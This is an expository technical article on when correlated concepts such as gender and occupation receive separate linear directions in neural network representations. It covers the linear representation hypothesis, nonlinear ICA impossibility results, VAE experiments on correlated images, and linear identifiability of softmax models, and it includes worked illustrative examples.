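# Theories of When Correlated Concepts Get Separate Linear Directions in Neural Networks

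## Correlated concepts, concept directions and the meanings of "separable"

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. This list, called the network's representation of the input, is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much work on interpreting and controlling networks relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts people recognise, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes, correspond to directions in that space. If this holds for gender, changing a text about a man to be about a woman moves its representation in the same direction, whatever else the text is about.

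The early evidence came from word vectors. In 2013 researchers reported that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread much later. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also list exceptions to it, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

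Concepts rarely vary independently. In most collections of English text, for example, nurses are women more often than engineers are. Being a nurse is still different from being a woman, and a network trained on such text could represent gender and occupation with two directions or with one. Theoretical papers on which of these happens use "correlated" and "separate" in several senses, and some of their apparent disagreements disappear once the terms are defined.

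### Latent concepts and the softmax

A latent concept is an unobserved variable, such as gender or occupation, that helps to generate the text or image. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) describes language with a set of binary latent concepts, which may depend on one another. A context fixes some of these concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, and the value of gender then determines whether the next word is "king" or "queen".

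A language model that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) works with two kinds of vector. It computes an embedding f(x) for the context x, and it holds an unembedding g(y) for each possible next token y. The softmax function turns their inner products into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the sum, which leaves

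log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = f(x) · (g(queen) − g(king)).

So the relative probability of two tokens in a given context depends only on the difference between their unembeddings. This is why the theory represents concepts as differences between vectors.

The formula describes only the last layer of a network. Lee and colleagues make this point in criticizing later uses of two theoretical papers, Jiang and colleagues (2024) and Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). The theorems in these two papers do not cover the middle layers, where studies of sentiment, for example, find that probing and steering work best.

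### Correlation, support and causal separability

Two concepts are correlated in a dataset when their values are statistically dependent. The support of a dataset is the set of concept combinations that occur in it, however rarely. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) separate support from correlation by defining the training support as the part of the grid of all combinations that appears in training, and assuming nothing about how the values are distributed.

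Causal separability is a property of the concepts themselves. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values, so that each can change while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian do not qualify, because no word can be both the French and the Russian version.

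An invented example makes the differences easier to see, and the arithmetic on it, here and later, comes from none of the cited works. Let G stand for gender (0 for a man, 1 for a woman) and O for occupation (0 for an engineer, 1 for a nurse), with these joint probabilities:

| | O = 0 | O = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| G = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| G = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each concept takes the value 1 half the time. The covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20 and each variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. All four combinations occur. In the limiting case, the probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, the correlation is 1, and the support contains only male engineers and female nurses. Gender and occupation are still causally separable in that case, because a male nurse is possible whether or not the dataset contains one.

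Two concepts can be strongly correlated even when all four combinations of their values occur. For example, combinations with probabilities of 0.495, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.495 give a correlation of 0.98. A missing combination does not guarantee a strong correlation either. If one combination never occurs and the other three each have probability one third, the correlation has a magnitude of only 0.5. The only firm implication is from causal separability to correlation. Two concepts that cannot both take the value 1 are always correlated in any dataset where both vary, because that combination has probability zero, whereas independence would give it a positive probability.

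A claim that two concepts are correlated also needs to specify the dataset. Park and colleagues observe that knowing a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French doesn't help much in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman, though language and gender may well be correlated in running text. Two datasets matter for the question of merged directions. The first is the network's training data, and the second is the set of examples that a researcher later runs through the trained network to find a direction in it. The correlations in the second can be quite different from those in the first.

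### Counterfactual pairs and concept directions

A counterfactual pair is two inputs or two tokens that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The concept direction is the direction of the difference between the pair's representations. Park and colleagues define a concept as linearly represented in the unembeddings if the differences for all its pairs point the same way, even if their lengths differ. Jiang and colleagues adopt the same definition. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish this from additive linearity, which also requires equal lengths.

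Two concepts have separable directions if each has a single direction that doesn't depend on the other's value, and the two directions are linearly independent (neither is a multiple of the other). They have entangled directions if they share one direction, or if the direction of one depends on the value of the other.

With two binary concepts, separable directions bring equal lengths with them. Write h(G, O) for the representation, u for the direction of gender and v for that of occupation. There are two routes from h(0,0) to h(1,1), one changing gender first and the other changing occupation first, and both must arrive at the same point. Since u and v are linearly independent, this is possible only if the gender step has the same length on both routes, and likewise the occupation step. After rescaling u and v and moving the origin, the representation is therefore

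h = G u + O v.

Good pairs are not always available. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept with no matching pair of tokens, and adds that a single pair can differ in several concepts at once. "Engineer" and "nurse" would be a poor pair for occupation if the model also treats "nurse" as more feminine. Pairing images is harder still, since a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in stroke and style. Sonthalia and colleagues had to approximate pairs by matching images to minimize the total distance between partners in the representation. They assumed that images close together there are similar in everything except the number.

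### Four meanings of "separable"

Writers use "separable", "disentangled" and similar words for at least four properties. From weakest to strongest:

1. Both concepts are linearly decodable: for each, a weighted sum of the vector's entries, compared with a threshold, gives the concept's value.
2. The concepts have linearly independent directions, each the same whatever the other's value.
3. Those directions are orthogonal, that is, at right angles under a stated inner product.
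4. Each concept has a neuron of its own, one entry of the vector that depends on it and on nothing else.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to distinguish the meanings of "separable". The example in each row of the table satisfies the meaning in the last column and all weaker ones, but not the next stronger one.

| Representation | h(0,0) | h(1,0) | h(0,1) | h(1,1) | Strongest meaning satisfied |
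|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (G, O + G×O) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) | linearly decodable |
| G(1, 0) + O(1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | independent directions |
| G(1, 1) + O(1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | orthogonal directions |
| G(1, 0) + O(0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | one neuron per concept |

In the first row, thresholding the first entry at one half gives gender, and thresholding the second at one half gives occupation. But changing an engineer's gender moves the vector by (1, 0), while changing a nurse's gender moves it by (1, 1), so gender has no single direction.

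Vision models show something close to this. Sonthalia and colleagues tested whether the step from two to three has one direction in 46 of them, both within a kind of image (dots, fingers, handwritten digits, spheres) and across kinds. They found a direction distinguishable from chance within a kind in every case, but it carried over detectably to another kind in only 46.9% of cases.

Decodability is also weak evidence because a representation usually has many more dimensions than a researcher has examples, and then almost any labelling is decodable on those examples. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, perfectly separated the training examples for all 148 concepts tested. Correlation makes decodability even weaker evidence. Suppose a network has completely merged gender and occupation and stores only the sum G + O. Guessing "woman" whenever the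 sum is at least 1 is wrong only for male nurses, so it is right 95% of the time on the data in the example. On a dataset where all four combinations are equally common, the same rule is right 75% of the time.

More than one direction may decode a concept well. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender in the representations that BERT, a language model from 2018, computes for short biographies. They used logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept. Each method found a subspace from which a classifier recovered gender as accurately as from the whole representation. Almost no gender information remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a good deal remained outside the logistic regression subspace. BERT evidently encodes gender redundantly, so a claim about the angle between "the" gender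 direction and an occupation direction may hold for one estimate of the gender direction but not another.

Most of the confusion over terms comes from the difference between independent and orthogonal directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls any two directions that are not orthogonal entangled, with gender and professional position as the example, on the grounds that moving along one also changes the other feature. This is true if one reads each concept by projecting onto its own direction, but not in general. In the second row of the table, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, yet the first entry minus the second gives G exactly, and the second entry alone gives O. Adding (1, 0) raises the reading of G by 1 and leaves the reading of O unchanged. Independent directions that are not orthogonal have to be read differently,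 but the angle does not by itself mix the concepts, so they count as separable in what follows.

### Changing one concept without the other

None of the four meanings guarantees that someone can change one concept in the network's output without changing the other, because the causal effect of a change depends on what later layers do with the representation. In the last row of the table, each concept has its own neuron. If the next layer predicts occupation from the sum of the two neurons, raising the gender neuron changes the predicted occupation, even though that neuron depends only on gender.

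*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. The team trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a longer, mostly zero vector whose entries are called features. Most features responded to only one concept. The team then steered the models by raising the feature most correlated with each concept, and measured how much the other concepts changed. On average, a feature's effect on its own concept was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the sum of its effects on the others, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features cannot explain the effects on other concepts. The strength of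 the steering might explain part of them, since the team set each feature to five times its largest ordinary activation.

Park and colleagues show that when gender and occupation are causally separable, the causal condition in the last layer is a zero inner product between the vector added to an embedding to change gender and the direction of occupation among the unembeddings. Adding the vector then doesn't change the softmax odds between "engineer" and "nurse", provided that the two words differ only in occupation.

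### How a correlated dataset makes separate directions look merged

Suppose that a network has separable directions, h = G u + O v, and that a researcher estimates the gender direction from examples with the joint probabilities in the table for G and O. With counterfactual pairs the answer is exact:

h(1, O) − h(0, O) = u.

A more common method subtracts the average representation of the men from that of the women. Among the women 90% are nurses, and among the men 10%, so

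(u + 0.9 v) − 0.1 v = u + 0.8 v.

The estimate contains a large share of the occupation direction, even though the network represents the two concepts in separate directions. The same method applied to occupation gives v + 0.8 u. If u and v are orthogonal and of equal length, the cosine of the angle between the two estimates is 1.6 / 1.64, or about 0.98, so the directions appear to be 13 degrees apart instead of 90. In the limiting case, both estimates equal u + v and the directions appear identical.

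An estimate from correlated examples therefore does not show that the network is entangled. Mueller and colleagues isolated this effect by freezing their two models and increasing only the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the data used to find the concepts. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse.

A linear classifier finds the weights that best separate the examples. These are the weights for reading a concept from the representation, and they may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the representation. In the second row of the earlier table, the weights for reading gender are (1, −1), but its direction is (1, 0). *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction between the normal of the separating plane and the direction of translation. *Navigating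 Neural Space* (2022) proposed avoiding this problem with a pattern-based vector, which is the covariance between representation and label divided by the variance of the label. For a binary label, this vector is the difference of class means, so it includes the term 0.8 v again.

A later paper, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), keeps the pattern-based vector but computes it from examples of a single class, because otherwise it would point along a mixture of the two concepts. In the example, this means comparing female nurses with male nurses, which gives u. The comparison relies on the male nurses, who make up 5% of the data, and it is impossible in the limiting case, where there are none.

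Pairs of tokens avoid this difficulty where they exist. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained to detect French could pick up that correlation, but the difference between a French word and its English counterpart would not reflect it.

### Identifiability

Even a perfect measurement of one network does not show whether another network, trained equally well on the same data, would have the same properties. Identifiability is the question of which properties all equally good models share. The data and the training objective determine only these shared properties, even if others are common in practice.

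The softmax formula gives a first example. Multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix A, and every embedding by the transpose of A's inverse. All the inner products stay as they were, and so do all the probabilities, as Park and colleagues point out. No training objective that depends only on those probabilities can prefer one version to the other. Now let the last three rows of the table of vectors describe unembeddings. An invertible matrix turns any one of them into any other, so the three belong to equally good models. Linear independence survives the change, while right angles and private neurons do not. (Park and colleagues respond by choosing a special inner product under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal.)

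In the last three rows, h(1,1) is the sum of h(1,0) and h(0,1), and every linear map preserves that relation. In the first row, h(1,1) is (1, 2) but the sum is (1, 1), so no linear map connects it with the others. Whether an equally good model could have a representation like the first row's depends on whether linear maps are the only freedom that training leaves. Researchers try to prove that they are with theorems on linear identifiability. Other kinds of training can leave much more freedom.

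## Why unlabelled data alone cannot tell correlated concepts apart

In unsupervised learning, a network trains on inputs alone, such as photographs without captions. A common method is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training also pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution, the prior, so that decoding random draws from the prior gives images like those in the training data. The prior is usually a Gaussian with independent entries. In the late 2010s many researchers hoped that such training would give each latent concept its own entry of the code, making the code an axis-aligned representation. They called this disentanglement. But quite different ways of encoding the same images can fit them equally well.

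### Two descriptions of the same data

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use body height and foot length as an example of correlated concepts. Tall people tend to have long feet, but it is easy to imagine either changing on its own. Suppose that height c₁ and foot length c₂, in standardized units, are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. (These numbers are invented, and the calculations with them come from none of the cited works.) Now describe each person by the sum s = c₁ + c₂, roughly overall size, and the difference d = c₁ − c₂, roughly proportion:

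Var(s) = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

Var(d) = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

Cov(s, d) = Var(c₁) − Var(c₂) = 0

Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so size (s) and proportion (d) are independent, although height (c₁) and foot length (c₂) are not. If a photograph is some function F(c₁, c₂), it is also F((s + d)/2, (s − d)/2). A decoder that starts from size and proportion can therefore produce the same photographs, with the same probabilities, as one that starts from height and foot length. We cannot tell from the photographs alone, however many we have, which pair of variables generated them.

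Size and proportion are one of many independent pairs. Dividing s and d by their standard deviations gives two independent Gaussians of unit variance, and every rotation of these gives another independent pair. One rotation gives c₁ and (c₂ − 0.8c₁)/0.6, which is foot length relative to what height predicts. No rotation gives both c₁ and c₂, because they are correlated. A method that looks for independent factors must therefore return some other pair, however much data it has.

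Statisticians knew about the rotation problem long before neural networks. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace it to factor analysis, where the density of independent unit-variance Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, so no rotation changes it. *DSReg* (2026) extends the point to current methods, where the same freedom limits any training objective that depends only on the distribution of the representations.

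What the network loses here is limited, though. With s and d as its two entries, the representation is

h = c₁(1, 1) + c₂(1, −1),

so each concept still has a single direction, and the two directions are even orthogonal. If s and d are rescaled to unit variance, the cosine between the directions becomes −0.8, but they remain linearly independent. In the terms of the four meanings of "separable", unlabelled Gaussian data with linear mixing fail to give each concept its own neuron, while separable directions survive. Nonlinear mixing can destroy those too.

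### From Darmois to the impossibility theorem

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent components from observed mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. When the mixing is linear and at most one component is Gaussian, the components can be recovered except for their order, sign and scale. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the true components are the least Gaussian combinations of the observations.

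This breaks down when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Georges Darmois showed why in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized his construction in 1999. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, give it in this form. Take any observed variables x₁ and x₂, however strongly they depend on each other, and define

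z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The second variable, z₂, is the rank of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. It is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so z₁ and z₂ are independent. Each further variable is the rank of the next x among cases that agree on all the earlier ones. For height and foot length, this construction again gives c₁ and (c₂ − 0.8c₁)/0.6, up to a rescaling of each.

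*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that, because z₁ depends on x₁ alone, any observed variable, even a single pixel, would count as an independent component, which is absurd. The construction also works after any initial scrambling of the variables, so there are infinitely many solutions. Non-Gaussian components no longer help, because the construction works for every distribution. According to *Publications*, Hyvärinen's annotated list of his papers, the 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

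Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this line of work into a theorem about disentanglement. Let z be a vector of two or more latent concepts with a density that factorizes, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…, which means that the concepts are continuous and independent. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. The proof builds f in four steps:

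1. Replace each concept by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which makes each concept a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix without zero entries. This mixes all the concepts but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

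A decoder that first inverts f and then applies the original decoder generates the same images from f(z) as the original decoder does from z. Suppose an unsupervised method recovers z exactly from these images. If the real concepts were f(z) instead, the method would receive the same images and still return z, which completely mixes the concepts in f(z). The method therefore cannot recover the real concepts in both cases.

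A small example, again worked out only for illustration, shows the effect on directions. In it, z₁ and z₂ are uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 replaces the Gaussians a and b with (a − b)/√2 and −(a + b)/√2.

| z | f(z) |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.50, 0.03) |

Raising z₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the code by (0.32, −0.32) when z₂ is 0.5, but by (0.32, −0.15) when z₂ is 0.9. The direction for z₁ depends on the value of z₂, so these are entangled directions. If the mixing can be any function, unlabelled data therefore cannot guarantee even a single direction per concept.

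Later citations often omit the theorem's limits. The theorem covers only independent concepts, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. It requires a density, so it does not apply directly to binary concepts. It also doesn't show that unsupervised disentanglement always fails. Real images have structure, and a network may happen to favour solutions that match it. Locatello and colleagues call this tendency an inductive bias, and the theorem implies that success depends on having the right one.

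Locatello and colleagues then tested whether the VAEs of the time had it. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the strength of the regularization mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

### Why a factorized prior favours the wrong pair

The impossibility theorem shows that when concepts are independent, the right latents and mixed ones fit the data equally well. Träuble and colleagues proved that when concepts are correlated, the mixed ones fit better. Their proposition assumes that the model's prior factorizes, the true distribution of the concepts does not, and a smooth invertible map turns one distribution into the other. Under these assumptions, a model can reach the highest possible likelihood (the probability it gives to the data) only if its latents are entangled,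 which in that paper means that they don't correspond one to one to the concepts.

For example, if height and foot length have separate, independent latents, the decoder will produce very tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data, which leaves less probability for realistic images.

The proof also shows how large the penalty is. When images reveal their concepts fully, the loss in average log-likelihood equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true distribution of the concepts and the one the model has learned. The smallest value a model with independent concepts can reach is the mutual information between them. For the Gaussian example this is

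−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51.

The mixed model gives a typical image about 1.7 times the probability density that the best disentangled model does. At a correlation of 0.98, the factor would be about 5. The disentangled model's disadvantage comes from the prior, so a prior that allowed correlated latents would remove it, but the two models would then only fit the data equally well.

### What VAEs did with correlated images

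To find out whether trained networks follow this theory, Träuble and colleagues introduced correlations into three standard collections of images: Shapes3D (a solid object in a coloured room), dSprites (flat white shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each of five datasets they correlated one pair of concepts by drawing their values with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α matches the ranges of the two concepts. The smaller σ is, the closer the values lie to a line and the stronger the correlation. All other concepts varied independently.

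The team trained the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, each with six regularization settings and five random seeds, for a total of 180 models per dataset and correlation strength and 2,880 in all. For each pair of concepts, they scored how much the two shared entries of the code. The table gives the correlated pair's average score and, for comparison, the median score of the other pairs at the strongest correlation.

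| Images | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D | object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D | object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites | orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
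| MPI3D | two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stronger correlation went with more sharing in all five datasets, but the size of the effect varied widely. It was large on Shapes3D and small on MPI3D, where the pair's sharing score was almost as high without any correlation. Weak correlations did little harm in any dataset.

The networks encoded the correlated pair much as in the Gaussian example. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, two entries of the code typically encoded both concepts. One entry varied along the line on which the concepts rise together, like their sum, and the other varied across it, like their difference. Many other rotations would have had the same likelihood. A 2019 result by Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius, which Träuble and colleagues cite, probably explains this pattern. VAEs tend to align their codes with the principal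 axes of the data, which are the sum and the difference for two positively correlated concepts of equal variance.

The problem was not visible in most standard disentanglement measures because they average over all concepts. It was visible in a fairness measure, which treats one concept of the pair as a protected attribute and measures how much predictions of the other depend on it. Unfairness by this measure increased as the two concepts became more correlated.

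Träuble and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to disentangle strongly correlated concepts, which is right if disentanglement means one entry per concept. But their own examples suggest that the concepts may still have separable directions. The best model trained on the strongest correlation between size and viewing angle could reconstruct images with combinations of the two that had essentially zero probability in training. In a plot of the two shared entries, lines of equal size and lines of equal angle formed a grid tilted against the axes, and the unseen combinations extended it in straight lines. The representation h = c₁(1, 1) + c₂(1, −1) would produce such a grid. This evidence comes from visually inspecting a handful of models, all trained on Shapes3D.

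### Repair with labels or with pairs

If a model has only mixed two correlated concepts linearly, a few labels should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear regression from the two entries that size and viewing angle shared in trained models to the true values of both. With 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, the entanglement score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 it was still 0.15, about twice that of other pairs. For the next weaker correlation, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to normal.

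Linear regression failed when no two entries of the code isolated the correlated pair, and when a concept such as colour had no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and viewing angle. The labelled images for this second method came from a distribution without the correlation, so they included combinations that were rare or absent in training.

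Weak supervision worked better. The network trains on pairs of images that differ in one concept, without a label for which one changed. The method, Ada-GVAE, encodes both images, treats the entry of the code that differs most as the one that changed, and forces the other entries to agree. This rules out encoding the sum s and the difference d, because both change when two photographs differ only in foot length, whereas only one entry changes in an axis-aligned code.

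The team trained 1,380 models in this way on the Shapes3D datasets, under three rules for drawing the pairs:

- In 360 models, the pairs respected the correlation. When one of the correlated concepts changed, its new value came from the values usual for the other, so the change was typically very small.
- In 720 models, the changed concept could take any value, as it could if an outside cause had produced the correlation and an experimenter intervened on one concept.
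- In 300 models, one concept caused the other, and only the cause could change freely.

Under all three rules, disentanglement improved greatly and was often perfect by the usual measure, however strong the correlation was. The first rule is the most informative because its pairs always followed the correlated distribution. The network could separate the concepts because its training used the fact that only one of them had changed, so it did not need examples of unusual combinations.

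### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem and the Darmois construction both assume that the inputs are independent draws with no other information, and that the function that produces them may be almost anything. Later results drop one assumption or the other.

Extra information can come from time. In the simplest version, the components of a time series are independent, but their distributions change from one known segment to the next. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that a proposed solution must then have independent components in every segment, which adds many constraints and excludes the false solutions. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) replaced the segment with any observed variable u and required the latents to be independent once u is known. This allows correlated concepts, provided that u accounts for the whole correlation. For example, if height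 and foot length were correlated only because the data included children, age could serve as u.

Other results restrict the mixing function. In 2022, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved that the components are identifiable if the function is a conformal map, which preserves angles. Such restrictions easily become too strong to be useful. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that if the function must also preserve lengths, only linear functions and shifts remain. Another option is to assume that each concept affects only a few observed variables.

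These restrictions on angles still assume independent components, so they don't cover correlated concepts. Two papers replace independence with assumptions that suit neural networks better: the function is piecewise linear, as it is in networks built from ReLU units, and the latents follow a mixture of several Gaussians. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) showed that the function is then identifiable up to a linear map and a shift, with no observed u. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves a similar result that allows any correlation between the latents and doesn't require the function to be continuous or invertible. The Gaussians in the mixture play the same role as the known segments of a time series, but don't have to be labelled.

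This matters for correlated concepts because a linear map can tilt and stretch directions but cannot merge them. Under Wu's conditions, a model that fits unlabelled data perfectly must give each latent a single direction, linearly independent of the others, even when the latents are correlated. These conditions are demanding because they require that the distribution of the data is known exactly, that there are as many observed variables as latents, and that no linear change of the latents leaves the mixture unchanged. The last condition excludes the single Gaussian of the height example. Even when all three hold, the latents need not be concepts that people would recognize.

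### Why next-token prediction is a different case

The impossibility theorem does not cover language models, although they also train on text that nobody has labelled. The theorem concerns a learner that models the distribution of its inputs and has a flexible decoder. Such a learner can scramble its latents in any way, because the decoder can undo the scrambling. A language model instead learns the probability of each next token given the context, and the next token acts as a label for that context.

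The embeddings of a softmax model can be scrambled in far fewer ways without changing its predictions, because changing the unembeddings can offset a linear map of the embeddings but generally not a nonlinear one. Wu therefore treats the identifiability of softmax models and that of generative models as different paradigms. The penalty that Träuble and colleagues derived does not apply here either, because next-token prediction does not require the entries of an embedding to be independent.

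## What training to predict with a softmax determines

Applying an invertible linear map to a softmax model's embeddings leaves its predictions unchanged if the unembeddings change to match. When the model has enough different tokens to predict, optimal models can differ only by such a map. This property is called linear identifiability. Because an invertible linear map keeps separable directions separable, either all optimal models separate gender from occupation or none do.

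### From equal probabilities to a linear map

Suppose two models give the same probability to every token in every context. One has embeddings f and unembeddings g, the other has f′ and g′, and all these vectors have d entries.

1. Choose a reference token y₀. The logarithm of P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x) is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) in one model and f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) in the other. The probabilities are equal, so these inner products are equal too.
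2. Choose d more tokens, y₁ to y_d. Make the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix L, and the corresponding differences in the other model the columns of L′. The d equations from step 1 become a single one, Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
3. If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = M f′(x), where M = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The matrix M depends only on unembeddings, so it is the same for every context. This rules out nonlinear distortions of the embeddings, because the unembeddings would have to change from context to context to offset one, and a softmax model has only one unembedding per token. By the same reasoning, the differences between unembeddings in the two models are related by the transpose of M's inverse if the embeddings span all d dimensions.

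If the second model represents gender and occupation as G u + O v, the first represents them as G Mu + O Mv. The directions Mu and Mv are linearly independent exactly when u and v are, so a model that merges the two concepts cannot match the predictions of one that separates them.

This derivation comes from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020). It applies to any model that computes probabilities from inner products in this way, including image classifiers, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The theorem determines the function from inputs to representations up to a linear map. The weights of such networks are never unique, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes.

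The argument grew out of nonlinear ICA. A few months earlier, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) had proved a similar theorem in *ICE-BeeM* for models that predict the input x from an observed variable y, with P(x | y) proportional to exp(−f(x) · g(y)). The features f of these models are unique up to a linear map and a shift. The theorem makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, whereas earlier results had required the latents to be independent, at least once y is known. The paper also covers latents that depend on each other in any way, as long as y acts on each one separately. Roeder and colleagues did not model how latents generate the data, which made their proof simpler.

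No two trained networks assign exactly equal probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close the representations of real networks come to differing only by a linear map. They computed how strongly two sets of representations correlate under the linear maps that maximize the correlation. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional representations, two networks that started from different random weights learned representations that were almost exactly linear maps of each other. In networks trained to match the top of a small photograph to its bottom, similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. Across four sizes of GPT-2, representations from the last layer, which the theorem covers, were more similar than those from three earlier layers.

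The GPT-2 result is weaker support than it seems. The four versions' representations differ in dimension, which the theorem doesn't allow for. A high average correlation also doesn't show that the models represent any particular concept similarly, especially one that accounts for little of the variation.

### The diversity condition

The requirement that L be invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires d + 1 tokens whose unembeddings differ in d linearly independent directions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) states the condition for both halves of the model: the embeddings must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between unembeddings. If two models make the same predictions and have the same number of dimensions, either both satisfy this version or neither does.

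A classifier with K labels has at most K − 1 independent differences, so it needs K ≥ d + 1 to fix all d dimensions of a representation. Ten labels can fix at most nine dimensions of a 64-dimensional representation. A language model usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so it has enough differences. Roeder and colleagues argue that these differences will also be independent, because random initialization has zero probability of making them exactly dependent.

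Near dependence is still possible, and it matters when the fit is only approximate. Suppose no two unembeddings differ by more than 0.01 along some direction. Moving an embedding by one unit in that direction then changes the difference between any two logits (the inner products that go into the softmax) by at most 0.01. Two models with almost identical predictions could therefore have embeddings that differ greatly in that direction.

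An invented case shows what can happen when the condition fails completely. Let the embedding of a text be

f = (G, O, k × G × O),

and let all the unembeddings have the same third entry. The third entry of f then adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax ignores, so the predictions are the same for every k. With k = 0, gender and occupation have separable directions. With k = 5, changing an engineer's gender moves the embedding by (1, 0, 0), but changing a nurse's gender moves it by (1, 0, 5). The data cannot determine which version a network learns.

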